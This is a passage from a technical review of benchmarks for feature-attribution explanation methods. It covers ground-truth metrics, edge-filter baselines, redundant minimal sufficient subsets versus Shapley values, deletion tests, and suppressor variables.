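| SHAP | 0.801 | 0.160 | 0.515 | 0.409 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.685 | 0.245 | 0.441 | 0.453 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.643 | 0.299 | 0.440 | 0.461 |

On the linear task, LIME ranks first by precision and third by noise share, but its lead in precision is smaller than the variation between the four repetitions. On the sparse task, SHAP and AGOP-IxG tie on precision, although SHAP assigns far more importance to noise features. AGOP-IxG filters each gradient to remove directions in which the model's gradients varied little over the training data. This filtering can shrink many small scores on noise features without changing which five features rank highest.

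Sometimes one method leads under nearly every metric. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* compares fifteen methods on nine metrics covering localisation, sensitivity to the predicted class and the model's response to changed pixels. A version of Integrated Gradients that averages over starting images of random noise came first on seven metrics and second on the other two. In both 2026 papers, the leading method is the one the paper proposes.

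### The RIGID problem and the edge filter

In XAI-TRIS, Clark and colleagues compared sixteen attribution methods and four baselines under all three metrics, training five models for each combination of problem, background and architecture. In most combinations, the attribution methods scored similarly. The EMD score and mass accuracy gave broadly consistent results, and no method was best in every combination under either metric.

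One exception is PatternAttribution, which multiplies an estimate of the signal in each feature by the model's weight for that feature. On white noise, it ranks clearly first by mass accuracy for two of the models in LIN and one in XOR, but not by the EMD score. This is probably because the best linear weights on white noise are proportional to the signal, so multiplying the two amounts to squaring the scores, which raises mass accuracy without changing the order of the pixels.

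The metrics also differ in RIGID, where the shape appears in a random place. On the smoothed backgrounds, the multi-layer perceptron and the convolutional network were almost equally accurate (99.5% and 100.0%), but explanations of the convolutional network scored higher. The gap was wider under mass accuracy than under the EMD score. Mass accuracy in RIGID also dropped most clearly from white noise to smoothed backgrounds, which Clark and colleagues attribute to explanations assigning importance to suppressor variables.

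Omissions can't explain much of this difference, because an explanation that shows only part of a compact RIGID shape loses at most about 0.15 of the EMD score. The scale of the EMD score is a more likely cause. By a rough calculation, a uniform heatmap scores about 0.73 if the shape is in the middle of the image and about 0.53 if it is near a corner. The same heatmap has a mass accuracy of about 0.04 wherever the shape is, counting the blurred rim as ground truth. The EMD score therefore has a narrower range in which to separate good explanations from bad ones, and it barely penalises importance on suppressors next to the shape. Because it depends on the shape's position, the baselines' EMD scores in RIGID may also have varied much more than their mass accuracy.

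The best-known result of XAI-TRIS holds under both metrics. A Laplace filter, which detects edges without using the model, outscored nearly all attribution methods in RIGID and XOR on smoothed backgrounds. It ranked first in RIGID for the multi-layer perceptron and close to first for the convolutional network.

The smoothing gives the filter a large advantage. A standard Laplace filter compares each pixel with its four neighbours, so it responds to abrupt changes in brightness and almost ignores gradual ones. Based on the width of the smoothing, it should reduce the background to about 1.4% of its original strength, while the edges of a shape keep a tenth or more of theirs. If the background were white noise, the filter would amplify it about 4.5 times. The EMD score's tolerance of near misses therefore only partly explains the filter's success. Mass accuracy gives no credit for near misses,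 so much of the filter's output must lie on ground-truth pixels, which include the blurred rim of each shape.

Later work narrowed this finding. Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) also found that edge filters did well in RIGID with smoothed backgrounds, where they matched or beat PatternLocal, the method the paper proposes. On brain scans with artificial lesions, which have no sharp edges, both filters scored worse than all five gradient-based methods on both earth mover's distance and mass accuracy.

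Whether attribution methods beat the baselines in XAI-TRIS depends on the metric. Clark and colleagues conclude from the EMD score and mass accuracy that popular methods often fail to do significantly better than random maps or edge filters. But in their appendix, most methods beat the baselines on precision for most combinations of model and problem. Weak importance scattered over the background would produce this pattern. It lowers the EMD score and mass accuracy, but it doesn't lower precision, which counts only the top k pixels, as long as the ground-truth pixels rank higher.

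### What happens when the weak scores are removed

The brain scans, which have three to five lesions each, show the trade-off between omissions and false inclusions more directly. Gjølbye and colleagues first scored the whole heatmaps, then scored only the regions with importance above 0.9. Lower values are better for both the earth mover's distance and the importance mass error.

| Method | Earth mover's distance, all scores | Mass error, all scores | Earth mover's distance, above 0.9 | Mass error, above 0.9 |
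|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |
| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 0.950 | 0.276 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| DeepLift | 0.103 | 0.897 | 0.171 | 0.569 |
| GradientShap | 0.102 | 0.898 | 0.158 | 0.554 |
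| Guided Backprop | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.167 | 0.803 |

With all scores included, the earth mover's distance and mass error rank the nine methods almost identically (rank correlation 0.97). When some scores are cut, the correlation falls to 0.67. PatternLocal then moves from eighth to first by the earth mover's distance, but it is sixth by mass error, with 83% of its importance still on healthy tissue.

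For all five gradient-based methods, the cut improved the mass error and worsened the earth mover's distance. Integrated Gradients' mass error fell from 0.894 to 0.538, while the average distance its importance had to move grew from about 18 pixels to about 30. The cut removed a lot of weak background importance, but it probably left only a few bright pixels, which can't cover several lesions in different parts of the brain. Importance on one lesion then has to move to the others to match the ground truth, which increases the distance. But a network could classify a scan from a single lesion, so omitting some of the others may have been correct.

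PatternLocal has a different advantage. It divides scans into patches of neighbouring pixels and selects about 2.5 patches per scan. A patch that overlaps or is near a lesion has a low transport cost, even if it is mostly healthy tissue.

Gjølbye and colleagues consider the cut version more realistic because people often look only at the most important regions. That is a reasonable view of how people use heatmaps, but the 0.9 cut-off moves one of the worst methods to first place on one of the two metrics. The cut-off therefore matters as much to the ranking as the choice of metric.

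### Tuning a method to a metric

Many attribution methods have settings that researchers can tune to improve a score. Arras and colleagues tuned each method separately for mass and rank accuracy, and the same version of a method usually scored best on both. However, the best way to combine the colour channels differed, with squared scores working best for mass accuracy and the largest channel working best for rank accuracy. The columns in their comparison are therefore not always based on exactly the same heatmaps.

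A method's settings can matter more than the choice between these metrics. Integrated Gradients measures importance relative to a reference image, and its inventors used a black one. It scored 0.27 under both metrics with that reference, but 0.71 by mass and 0.53 by rank with a uniform image in the dataset's average colour. The black reference would have moved it from third place, or a tie for third, to ninth out of eleven under either metric. SmoothGrad would have lost at least 0.10 by mass and 0.08 by rank with the settings its inventors recommend.

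Gjølbye and colleagues tuned more systematically, trying up to 200 configurations per method to minimise the earth mover's distance. However, PatternLocal had four adjustable settings, LIME had one, and Saliency, DeepLift, Guided Backprop and the edge filters had none, so the tuning could help PatternLocal more than the other methods.

PatternLocal may also benefit from how the metric treats omissions. Like LIME, it approximates the model near one image with a linear function. It then scores each feature by how strongly the feature varies with that function's output across similar training images. This scoring removes importance from suppressors, but it can also add importance to features that the model ignores.

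In the earlier example, two features each equal the label plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If a linear model uses only x₁, its output has a covariance of 1.25 with x₁ and 1 with x₂. A global version of the method would therefore give x₂ about 44% of the importance, even though the model ignores it. This explanation would score higher on precision and the EMD score than one that correctly highlighted x₁ alone, while both would get the maximum score on mass accuracy. The effect would be smaller if the two features were less correlated among the similar images.

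Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned the methods for mean squared error, which averages the squared difference between heatmap and ground truth over all pixels. They repeated this for a multi-layer perceptron and a convolutional network on 8 by 8 images, and plotted the earth mover's distance, the mass error and the mean squared error for each combination. They do not say whether the order of the methods changed.

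We would learn little about omissions even from a clear answer, because both tuning objectives penalise them. If the heatmap and the ground truth each have a maximum of 1, every missed pixel adds as much squared error as a background pixel highlighted at full strength. In the 64-pixel image with a T and an L, a heatmap that shows only the T has an error of 4/64, and so does one that shows both shapes and four background pixels. It would be more useful to tune one version of each method for mass accuracy, although this would favour settings that concentrate importance on very few pixels.

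In another experiment, Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced the white noise in the XOR problem with smoothed noise, which introduces suppressors. Every method except PatternLocal got worse on all three metrics (earth mover's distance, mass error and squared error). An accurate model must use both shapes in XOR, so the objection that the metrics penalize faithful omissions applies less here. The result is good evidence that PatternLocal reduces false inclusions, even if one doubts its ranking on the brain scans.

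### Low scores without a penalty for omissions

GECOBench suggests that omissions are not the main reason for poor scores. If they were, explanations of accurate models should score much better on a metric that ignores omissions, such as mass accuracy. In the January 2026 version, Wilming and colleagues fine-tuned BERT in four ways to classify sentences by grammatical gender, and scored the explanations by mass accuracy alone.

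| Parts of BERT trained for the task | Accuracy, all gendered words changed | Accuracy, only subject words changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 56.6% |
| Classification layer | 98.7% | 90.2% |
| Classification layer, word embeddings from scratch | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Classification layer, existing embeddings adjusted | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| Classification layer, embeddings and attention adjusted | 99.7% | 98.8% |

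Most attribution methods had a mass accuracy below 0.25 on the dataset with only subject words changed, but they often exceeded 0.25 on the other dataset. Integrated Gradients consistently beat the other attribution methods and random scores on BERT, but not the Pattern Variant baseline, which ignores the model.

Mass accuracy ignores omissions, so these scores are low because most of the importance fell on words outside the ground truth. Either the attribution methods were wrong, or the models responded to those words. Wilming and colleagues suggest that suppressors and gender biases from BERT's original training both contribute.

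The scores also varied between models that were about equally accurate. On the dataset with all gendered words changed, explanations were better for the two models with new or adjusted embeddings and unchanged attention layers than for the other two fine-tuned models. Wilming and colleagues also trained a much smaller network, with one attention layer, only on this task. For that network, Input × Gradient replaced Integrated Gradients as the best attribution method and scored very close to Pattern Variant. The ranking of methods can therefore change with the model even when the metric stays the same.

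### Are omissions behind the changes?

The penalty for omissions probably contributes to two of the reorderings above. SmoothGrad did worse relative to other methods on rank accuracy when the ground truth was expanded to include objects that the question did not ask about. The gradient-based methods fell behind PatternLocal on the earth mover's distance when only their strongest scores were kept. The other reorderings depend more on how concentrated the scores are, or on whether a metric gives credit for near misses.

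Even these two cases don't show that a metric penalised faithful explanations. That would require knowing which features each model used, and none of the four benchmarks varied only this. Arras and colleagues came closest, by repeating their comparison with questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself. The best methods' scores barely changed, and Arras and colleagues concluded that the network mainly uses the object the question is about, whatever the question type. But this conclusion relies on the explanations that the benchmark is supposed to test.

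LIN is the natural place to look for the effect because a network can classify its images from either shape. Clark and colleagues found similar scores for all three architectures on LIN in most cases, but they did not establish whether any network relied on one shape more than the other. Their boxplots combine results from five trained models, some of which may have used both shapes and some mainly one, so a low EMD score on LIN does not necessarily mean that the attribution method made a mistake.

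## Can one prediction have several correct explanations?

Even when we know exactly how a model works, it may be unclear which features an explanation should highlight. Suppose a program flags a message as a complaint if it contains "broken" or "refund". It flags "The kettle arrived broken and I want a refund", and would have done so with either word alone, so an explanation could reasonably name either word or both. Different models may rely on different subsets of the ground-truth features, but in this example it is ambiguous which features a single model used.

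### Enough for the output, or a share of the credit

One way to explain the output is to look for a minimal sufficient subset. This is a set S of the input's features that gives the same output as the whole input x, and stops doing so if it loses any features:

m(S) = m(x), and m(S′) ≠ m(x) for every smaller set S′ inside S,

where m(S) is the model's output when it sees only S. The complaint program has two such subsets for this message, {broken} and {refund}.

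Shapley values instead divide the output among the features. They come from game theory, where they split a team's winnings among its players. To compute them, one adds the features to an empty input one at a time, records how much each changes the output when it arrives, and averages over all possible orders. With n features, feature i gets

wᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ m(S ∪ {i}) − m(S) ],

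where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The SHAP method estimates these values. In the example, "broken" arrives before "refund" in half of the orders and adds 1, and in the other half it adds nothing. Each word therefore gets 0.5.

If the program instead required both words, each would still get 0.5, because whichever word came second would add 1. The only minimal sufficient subset would be {broken, refund}. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, so only the subsets show whether the words are substitutes or are needed together. But someone who sees only the subset {broken} cannot tell that "refund" would have triggered the same output.

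*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) works through several cases with simple invented models, so that nobody can dispute how the model reached its output. One model scores film reviews, returning 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0.

| Review | Output | Minimal sufficient subset | Shapley values |
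|---|---|---|---|
| "The movie was good, it was actually nice." | 0.7 | {nice} | nice 0.4, good 0.3 |
| "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." | 0.9 | {very, good} | good 0.417, nice 0.367, very 0.116 |

In the second review, "nice" gets about three times as much credit as "very", although the model never reached the rule about "nice". This calculation is correct because Shapley values reflect how the model behaves on all partial versions of the review. In versions without "good", adding "nice" would raise the score to 0.7, and adding "very" would do nothing. The subset only shows which words are enough to produce the output on the full review.

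Each kind of explanation can also be misleading. Another invented model adds up a beer's scores for appearance, smell and taste, and caps the total at 1. For a review that mentions an amazing appearance (1), a good smell (0.6) and a bad taste (−0.6), the only minimal sufficient subset is {amazing, appearance}. It leaves out smell and taste because their scores cancel out, although the model used both.

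A third model scores only a beer's smell, by matching each opinion word to the nearest word for an aspect of the beer. For "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", it correctly uses "peculiar". But when the Shapley calculation removes "Tastes", "smell" becomes the nearest aspect word to "horrible". As a result, "Tastes" gets a value of 0.26 and "peculiar" only −0.13. Camburu and colleagues call this an artefact of removing words, and suggest showing users both kinds of explanation, since neither is complete.

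They also criticise earlier experiments for comparing the two kinds of method on synthetic data as if both had the same target. The two targets happened to coincide on those datasets, but they sometimes differ on a benchmark with redundant features.

Redundancy of this kind also occurs in large image classifiers. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a search for minimal sets of image patches that preserved at least 90% of the network's confidence. The search covered 5,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 49 patches. About 30% of the photographs had more than one such set when two sets counted as different only if they shared at most one patch. Allowing more overlap would presumably raise this share.

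### Why a backup defeats a deletion test

Researchers often test an explanation by changing the input and running the model again. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text models, define two such tests for a rationale, meaning a set of highlighted words r. If m is the probability that the model gives to its original prediction,

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r), and comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r).

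Confusingly, a good rationale has a low sufficiency score, which measures how much confidence the model loses when it sees only the highlighted words. It has a high comprehensiveness score, which measures how much confidence the model loses without those words.

The table applies both tests to the complaint program and to the stricter version that requires both words.

| Highlighted words | Sufficiency, either word needed | Comprehensiveness, either word needed | Sufficiency, both words needed | Comprehensiveness, both words needed |
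|---|---|---|---|---|
| "kettle" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "broken" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "broken" and "refund" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The whole message | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For the original program, {broken} is a correct subset explanation and has perfect sufficiency. But it has the worst possible comprehensiveness, the same as "kettle", because deleting "broken" leaves "refund", which produces the same output.

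A subset explanation fails in this way only if another sufficient set survives the deletion intact. Camburu and colleagues give the review "Tastes good, refreshing" to a model that scores taste. The model needs the word "Tastes" and at least one of the two compliments, which are worth 0.6 each, so the minimal sufficient subsets are {Tastes, good} and {Tastes, refreshing}. Deleting either subset also removes "Tastes" from the other, so the score drops to zero.

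The whole message passes both tests, a weakness that *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) points out. The paper proposes gradually removing words from the rationale and tracking how both scores change. If "broken" is removed from the rationale {broken, refund}, sufficiency stays perfect for the original program but comprehensiveness collapses. The reverse happens for the stricter program. The changes in both scores can therefore show whether words are substitutes or work only in combination.

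The LIME results that DeYoung and colleagues report show signs of backups. On movie reviews, keeping only LIME's highest-ranked words lowered the model's confidence by 0.093 on average, and deleting them lowered it by only 0.187. On e-SNLI, a dataset of short sentence pairs, the drops were 0.389 and 0.437. Reviewers tend to state their verdict more than once, so a small drop from deletion is expected. However, length may account for part of the difference between the datasets, because the tests keep or delete fixed percentages of the text, and 10% of a 16-word input is only one or two words.

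The two tests can even rank two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* with a model that has four yes-or-no features and outputs 20 when all four are present.

| Highlighted features | Loss when only these remain | Loss when these disappear |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 13 | 15 |
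| 3 and 4 | 14 | 19 |

The first pair is the better explanation by sufficiency, and the second is better by comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the two tests measure different quantities, so neither is more accurate than the other. A highlighted set can mean "these features are enough" or "the output depends on these features", and one has to decide which meaning is intended before choosing a test.

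### A metric meant to allow for alternatives

Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, designed a metric partly to solve the problem of backups. They object that deletion tests assume a single correct explanation and penalise a heatmap that correctly shows one of several. Their alternative, Minimality-Sufficiency Integration (MSI), starts by splitting the heatmap at a threshold α, often 0.5, into relevant and irrelevant pixels. The score is

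MSI = base score − mask penalty,

where the mask penalty is the fraction of the image that counts as relevant. The base score is the average of two differences:

- Show(relevant) − Show(irrelevant), which is the model's accuracy when it sees only the relevant pixels, minus its accuracy when it sees only the rest.
- AUC(show) − AUC(hide), which compares average accuracy as the cut-off moves from α to 1. "Show" keeps only the pixels above the cut-off. "Hide" first removes everything below α, then removes the pixels above the cut-off.

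Singh and colleagues illustrate MSI with two masks for an image of a handwritten digit on a noisy background. The model predicts correctly from either mask, but the second also covers a large irrelevant area. The masks score almost the same on standard insertion and deletion tests, which add or remove pixels in order of importance. Their MSI scores are 0.617 for the compact mask and −0.019 for the large one. The example shows that MSI penalises the inclusion of irrelevant areas, but the two masks aren't alternative explanations.

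To see how MSI treats real alternatives, suppose an image has two separate regions, each covering 10% of the image and each enough for a correct prediction. Let accuracy be 1 if at least one region is visible and 0 otherwise. A heatmap that gives full importance to one region gets 0 for the first difference, because the model still predicts correctly from the other region. It gets 1 for the second difference, because "hide" removes the highlighted region at the start. Its MSI is (0 + 1)/2 − 0.1 = 0.4. A heatmap that highlights both regions equally gets (1 + 1)/2 − 0.2 = 0.8.

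MSI is thus more lenient than a plain deletion test, which would give the first heatmap a score of zero, but it still favours covering every alternative. If each region covers a fraction a of the image, a heatmap covering one region scores 0.5 − a and a heatmap covering both scores 1 − 2a, which is higher for any a below one half. Singh and colleagues describe this as intentional. They write that the first difference encourages a separation between "all the relevant regions" and the other pixels.

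This fits poorly with LAX, the explanation method they propose alongside the metric. Its training rewards concentrated heatmaps that preserve the prediction, but does not reward finding a second region. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, LAX did better than Grad-CAM on an insertion test (0.739 against 0.637) and worse on a deletion test, where lower is better (0.581 against 0.384). Singh and colleagues attribute this mixed result to multiple informative regions. LAX also had the higher MSI (0.007 against −0.225), but only because its masks were smaller. Grad-CAM had the higher base score.

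### The house and the triangle

Benchmarks with planted answers have the same ambiguity. Several well-known ones for graph neural networks plant a five-node "house", a square with a triangle on top, in a larger random graph and count the whole house as the ground truth. But part of the house can be just as informative. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, studied a dataset in which every graph contains either a house or a ring of five nodes. The graphs with a ring average two links per node, so the ring is their only closed loop. A triangle or a square can therefore occur only in the graphs with a house, and finding either one is enough to tell the classes apart. An explanation that highlights only the triangle misses two of the five ground-truth nodes, although those two would have added no information about the label.

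A trained network can rely on only part of such a motif. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) examines a network with 99.64% accuracy on a dataset that includes a variant of the house. In tests, the network often put other motifs in the same class as this variant if they shared a simpler feature with it, so it had evidently learned a looser rule than intended.

The alternative explanation can lie outside the planted motif. In the dataset with houses and rings, a house has six links and a ring has five, so the average number of links per node is 2.08 in graphs with a house and exactly 2 in graphs with a ring. A network can therefore classify every graph correctly by this average. Fontanesi and colleagues created a second ground truth, made up of the nodes with the most links, and scored explanations of equally accurate networks against both ground truths. A perfect explanation scores 1, and random explanations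 score about 0.5.

| Network and attribution method | Score against the planted motifs | Score against highly connected nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Graph Echo State Network, CAM | 0.769 | 1.0 |
| Graph Isomorphism Network, Integrated Gradients | 1.0 | 0.412 |
| Graph convolution network, CAM | 0.843 | 0.965 |

Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that the first network learned the average and the other two learned the motifs. The first two rows fit this conclusion well, but the third does not. The reasoning is also partly circular, because it uses explanations to find out what the networks learned. However, counting links shows that the data allow a second perfect rule, and this result doesn't depend on any explanation.

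Planted motifs can still be useful for ranking attribution methods. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) reports a strong positive correlation, on three datasets, between rankings based on planted motifs and rankings based on sufficiency and necessity tests. But two metrics can produce the same overall ranking of methods and still both give a low score to a correct explanation of a particular prediction.

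### Best match, union or common core

If a benchmark's makers know several valid sets, they can score an explanation against the best match among the sets, their union, or only the features common to all of them. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) use the best match in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*. Their example is a dataset of molecules in which a carbon ring with either an NH₂ or an NO₂ group is a valid explanation for classifying a molecule as mutagenic. They compute the Jaccard index (intersection over union) for each valid set and keep the highest result. DeYoung and colleagues are more forgiving and count a rationale as a match if this index exceeds 0.5 for any reference rationale.

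The beer review shows how the options differ. Its valid sets, {Tastes, good} and {Tastes, refreshing}, share only "Tastes", and their union has three words. Suppose the review also contains "today", which the model ignores. The table gives the Jaccard index under each option.

| Highlighted words | Best match | Union | Shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes, good | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Tastes, good, refreshing | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |
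| Tastes, good, today | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| good, refreshing | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Tastes | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 |

Best match is the only option that gives a full score to a minimal sufficient subset. It has no penalty for omitting a backup, but it counts including the backup as a false inclusion. Adding "refreshing", which affects the model's output, lowers the score as much as adding "today", which does not. Correct Shapley values would also get less than a full score. They are 0.4 for "Tastes" and 0.1 for each compliment, so any one valid set contains at most 0.5/0.6, or 83%, of the importance.

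Scoring against the union rewards naming backups, but it also penalises leaving them out and doesn't distinguish harmless omissions from serious ones. For example, {tastes, good} is enough for the prediction and {good, refreshing} is not, yet both score 0.67. Replacing the Jaccard index with importance mass accuracy would remove the penalty for omissions. Both sets and the Shapley values would then score 1, but so would "refreshing" alone.

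Counting only the features shared by all sufficient subsets as correct makes every replaceable feature a false inclusion, so it penalizes every sufficient explanation. This identifies the features the model needs, which is useful, but there may be none. The complaint program's two sufficient subsets have no word in common, so no explanation could score above zero.

Another drawback of the union is that giving a neural network more of the evidence doesn't always make it more certain. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) shows a set of pixels that is enough for a classifier to recognise a ladybug. Adding 20 more pixels from the same photograph changes the classifier's answer to a newt. The union of two sufficient sets might therefore not be sufficient. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) uses the stricter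 term "super sufficient" for a set that stays sufficient whatever else is added to it.

For a model like the beer scorer, two separate measurements would avoid most of these problems. The first checks whether the explanation contains at least one complete valid set, and the second measures how much of its importance lies outside the union of all valid sets. {Tastes, good} and the full set of three words would score perfectly on both, {good, refreshing} would fail the first, and {Tastes, good, today} would score lower only on the second. A heatmap with graded scores would still need a rule for which features count as included.

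Most of these options require a complete list of valid sets. Checking whether an explanation contains a valid set does not. For the beer scorer, we can run the model on the highlighted words alone and see whether the score stays at 0.6. The complete list can be very long. If a model needs one word from each of ten pairs of synonyms, a text with all twenty words has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal sufficient subsets. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that the number can grow exponentially with the number of features even for a single decision tree, which people usually consider easy to interpret. Some search methods return only part of the list. The one in *What made you do this?* (2018) finds subsets that don't overlap, so for the beer review it would stop after finding one, because it would already have used "Tastes".

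The sets also have to be valid for the model, not just for the data. Suppose a molecule contains both NH₂ and NO₂, but the network learned to recognise only NO₂. Under best match, an explanation that highlighted the ring with NH₂ would get a perfect score, although the NH₂ had no effect on the output. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a network may rely on a rationale other than the ground truth. Their synthetic data generator gives each prediction a single ground truth to avoid redundant answers, but even then a network may need only part of it.

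The right option also depends on what people will do with the explanation. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, give the example of a rejected loan applicant, who needs a list without false positives so that acting on the listed features changes the decision. But when features are redundant, a list without false positives may not be enough. If a bank rejects anyone with a low income or a high debt, and the applicant has both, "low income" is a minimal sufficient subset and contains no false positive. Raising the applicant's income still wouldn't get them the loan, because their debt alone is enough for a rejection.

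## Why do some researchers treat a falsely included feature as the worse error?

People who see a gene or a patch of pixels highlighted usually assume that it carries information about the disease or object in question. Haufe, Wilming, Clark and their co-workers, who built XAI-TRIS, EXACT and GECOBench, argue that most uses of feature attribution depend on this assumption and that popular methods often make it false. They are more forgiving of omissions, because an accurate model may not have needed the omitted feature. (False positives and false negatives here are again relative to the ground-truth features, except where the used features come up by name.)

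### A rule that runs in one direction

In the April 2026 revision of *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues define the statistical association property. An attribution method has this property if, for every feature Xⱼ and the label Y,

Xⱼ receives importance ⇒ Xⱼ and Y are statistically associated.

Xⱼ is associated with the label if knowing its value alone helps predict the label better than having no information. Its importance also has to be statistically significant, so tiny random scores don't count.

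The property rules out false positives but permits any number of omissions, because a feature can be associated with the label and still receive no importance. In the LIN problem, a heatmap that highlights only the T satisfies the property, but adding a single background pixel to a heatmap of both shapes violates it. An empty heatmap also satisfies it, which is why Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary but not sufficient.

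### Features that help without being informative

The property would matter little if accurate models relied only on features associated with the label. Suppressor variables are the exception. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who should have fasted before a diabetes test but ate breakfast. The reading is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise,

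where diabetes is 1 or 0. The size of the breakfast alone says nothing about whether the patient has diabetes, but a good model should take it into account because a large breakfast can explain a high reading. In this simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. At a reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is about 97% if the patient ate 30 units of carbohydrates, and about 0.2% if they ate 90. Shapley values therefore count carbohydrates as evidence against diabetes, and a careless reader might conclude that big breakfasts prevent it.

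Haufe and colleagues use a simpler case, Example A:

X₁ = Y + H₁ and X₂ = H₂,

where Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and H₁ and H₂ are noise. Only X₁ contains the label, but the two noise terms are correlated. If their standard deviations are s₁ and s₂ and their correlation is c, the best linear classifier has the weights

w₁ = α and w₂ = −α c s₁/s₂, with α = 1/√(1 + (c s₁/s₂)²).

With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are 0.70 for the informative feature, X₁, and −0.71 for the uninformative one, X₂. The negative weight subtracts the shared noise from X₁. A model that uses only X₁ is right 86.8% of the time, one that uses only X₂ 50%, and one that uses both 96.9%. Leaving out the suppressor, X₂, would therefore more than quadruple the errors.

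The raw weights somewhat exaggerate the role of X₂ because X₁ varies more. In this example, SHAP in its usual form multiplies each weight by the feature's value, which still gives the suppressor about a third of the importance, a large false positive.

Other methods have the same problem. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores that common methods give in this example. Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and permutation importance all assign importance to X₂. Accuracy also falls when X₂ is removed, so a benchmark based on deletion would give a method a better score for highlighting the suppressor.

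The Pattern method, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, gives X₂ an importance of exactly zero. The covariance of X₂ is 0.36 with 0.70X₁ and −0.36 with −0.71X₂, and these cancel only because the model has the best possible weights. If a model used X₁ alone, Pattern would give X₂ about 22% of the importance, even though X₂ is unrelated to the label. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that Pattern and its successors, including PatternLocal, have the association property only under certain conditions.

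### What people do with a highlighted suppressor

Haufe and colleagues name scientific discovery as one of three main uses of feature attribution that suppressors can undermine. A biologist who follows up a highlighted suppressor may waste an experiment on a gene that has nothing to do with the disease. Repeating the analysis on new patients would not expose the mistake, because the suppressor's relationship to the informative gene is stable and the method would highlight the suppressor again. Haufe and colleagues worry that experts might then adapt their beliefs to the explanations.

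People also use explanations to find out what to change. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse the model's decision. In Example A, the counterfactual changes both features by almost the same amount, but changing X₂ in the real world would have no effect on Y.

Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that changing X₁ would have no effect on Y either, because Y causes X₁, as a disease causes a symptom. Requiring the association property therefore rules out only some useless interventions, and finding useful ones requires knowing what causes what.

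People also use heatmaps to decide whether to trust a model. Suppose a hiring model puts weight on an applicant's sex. That weight may reflect sex's value as evidence about job performance, or it may remove an irrelevant difference between men and women from another feature. In the second case, deleting sex from the inputs can make the predictions depend on it more. In Example A, the best model's output is uncorrelated with X₂, but removing X₂ and relying on X₁ alone raises the correlation to 0.53. A regulator who ordered X₂ removed because a heatmap highlighted it would create the dependence they wanted to prevent.

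How often this happens is unclear. Haufe and colleagues say that suppressors are widespread and give the example of age, which may be unrelated to a disease but affects a patient's normal blood pressure. Wilming and colleagues concede in their earlier benchmark paper that the effect on explanations in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

The association property also doesn't rule out some misleading explanations. In another of Martin and Haufe's simulations, a model predicts diabetes from blood glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index. A higher body mass index is associated with a higher risk, but its Shapley values suggest the opposite because the model has already accounted for the two sugar measurements. Highlighting body mass index still satisfies the property, because it is associated with the label, even though the explanation gets the direction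 wrong.

### Is the heatmap wrong about the model?

One objection is that the model in Example A does depend on X₂. Raising X₂ by 1 while holding X₁ fixed lowers the output by 0.71, so highlighting X₂ is correct if the standard is which features the model uses.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) recommends different versions of Shapley values for two purposes. An applicant who asks why a model made its prediction needs an explanation that is true to the model, so the paper recommends interventional values, which replace the missing features without regard to the known ones. A biologist looking for the causes of a disease needs an explanation that is true to the data, so it recommends observational values, which fill in the missing features with values that are plausible given the known ones. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives the same advice but warns that interventional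 values may test the model on combinations of features far from anything in its training data.

This compromise would not satisfy Haufe and colleagues, because both versions credit the suppressor. Wilming and colleagues show that in Example A the observational value of X₂ contains half of its interventional value, plus a term that depends on X₁. An explanation can therefore account for the correlations in the data and still highlight a feature unrelated to the label.

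Haufe and colleagues' own reply is that examples like these call into question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In their Example B,

X₁ = Y − X₂,

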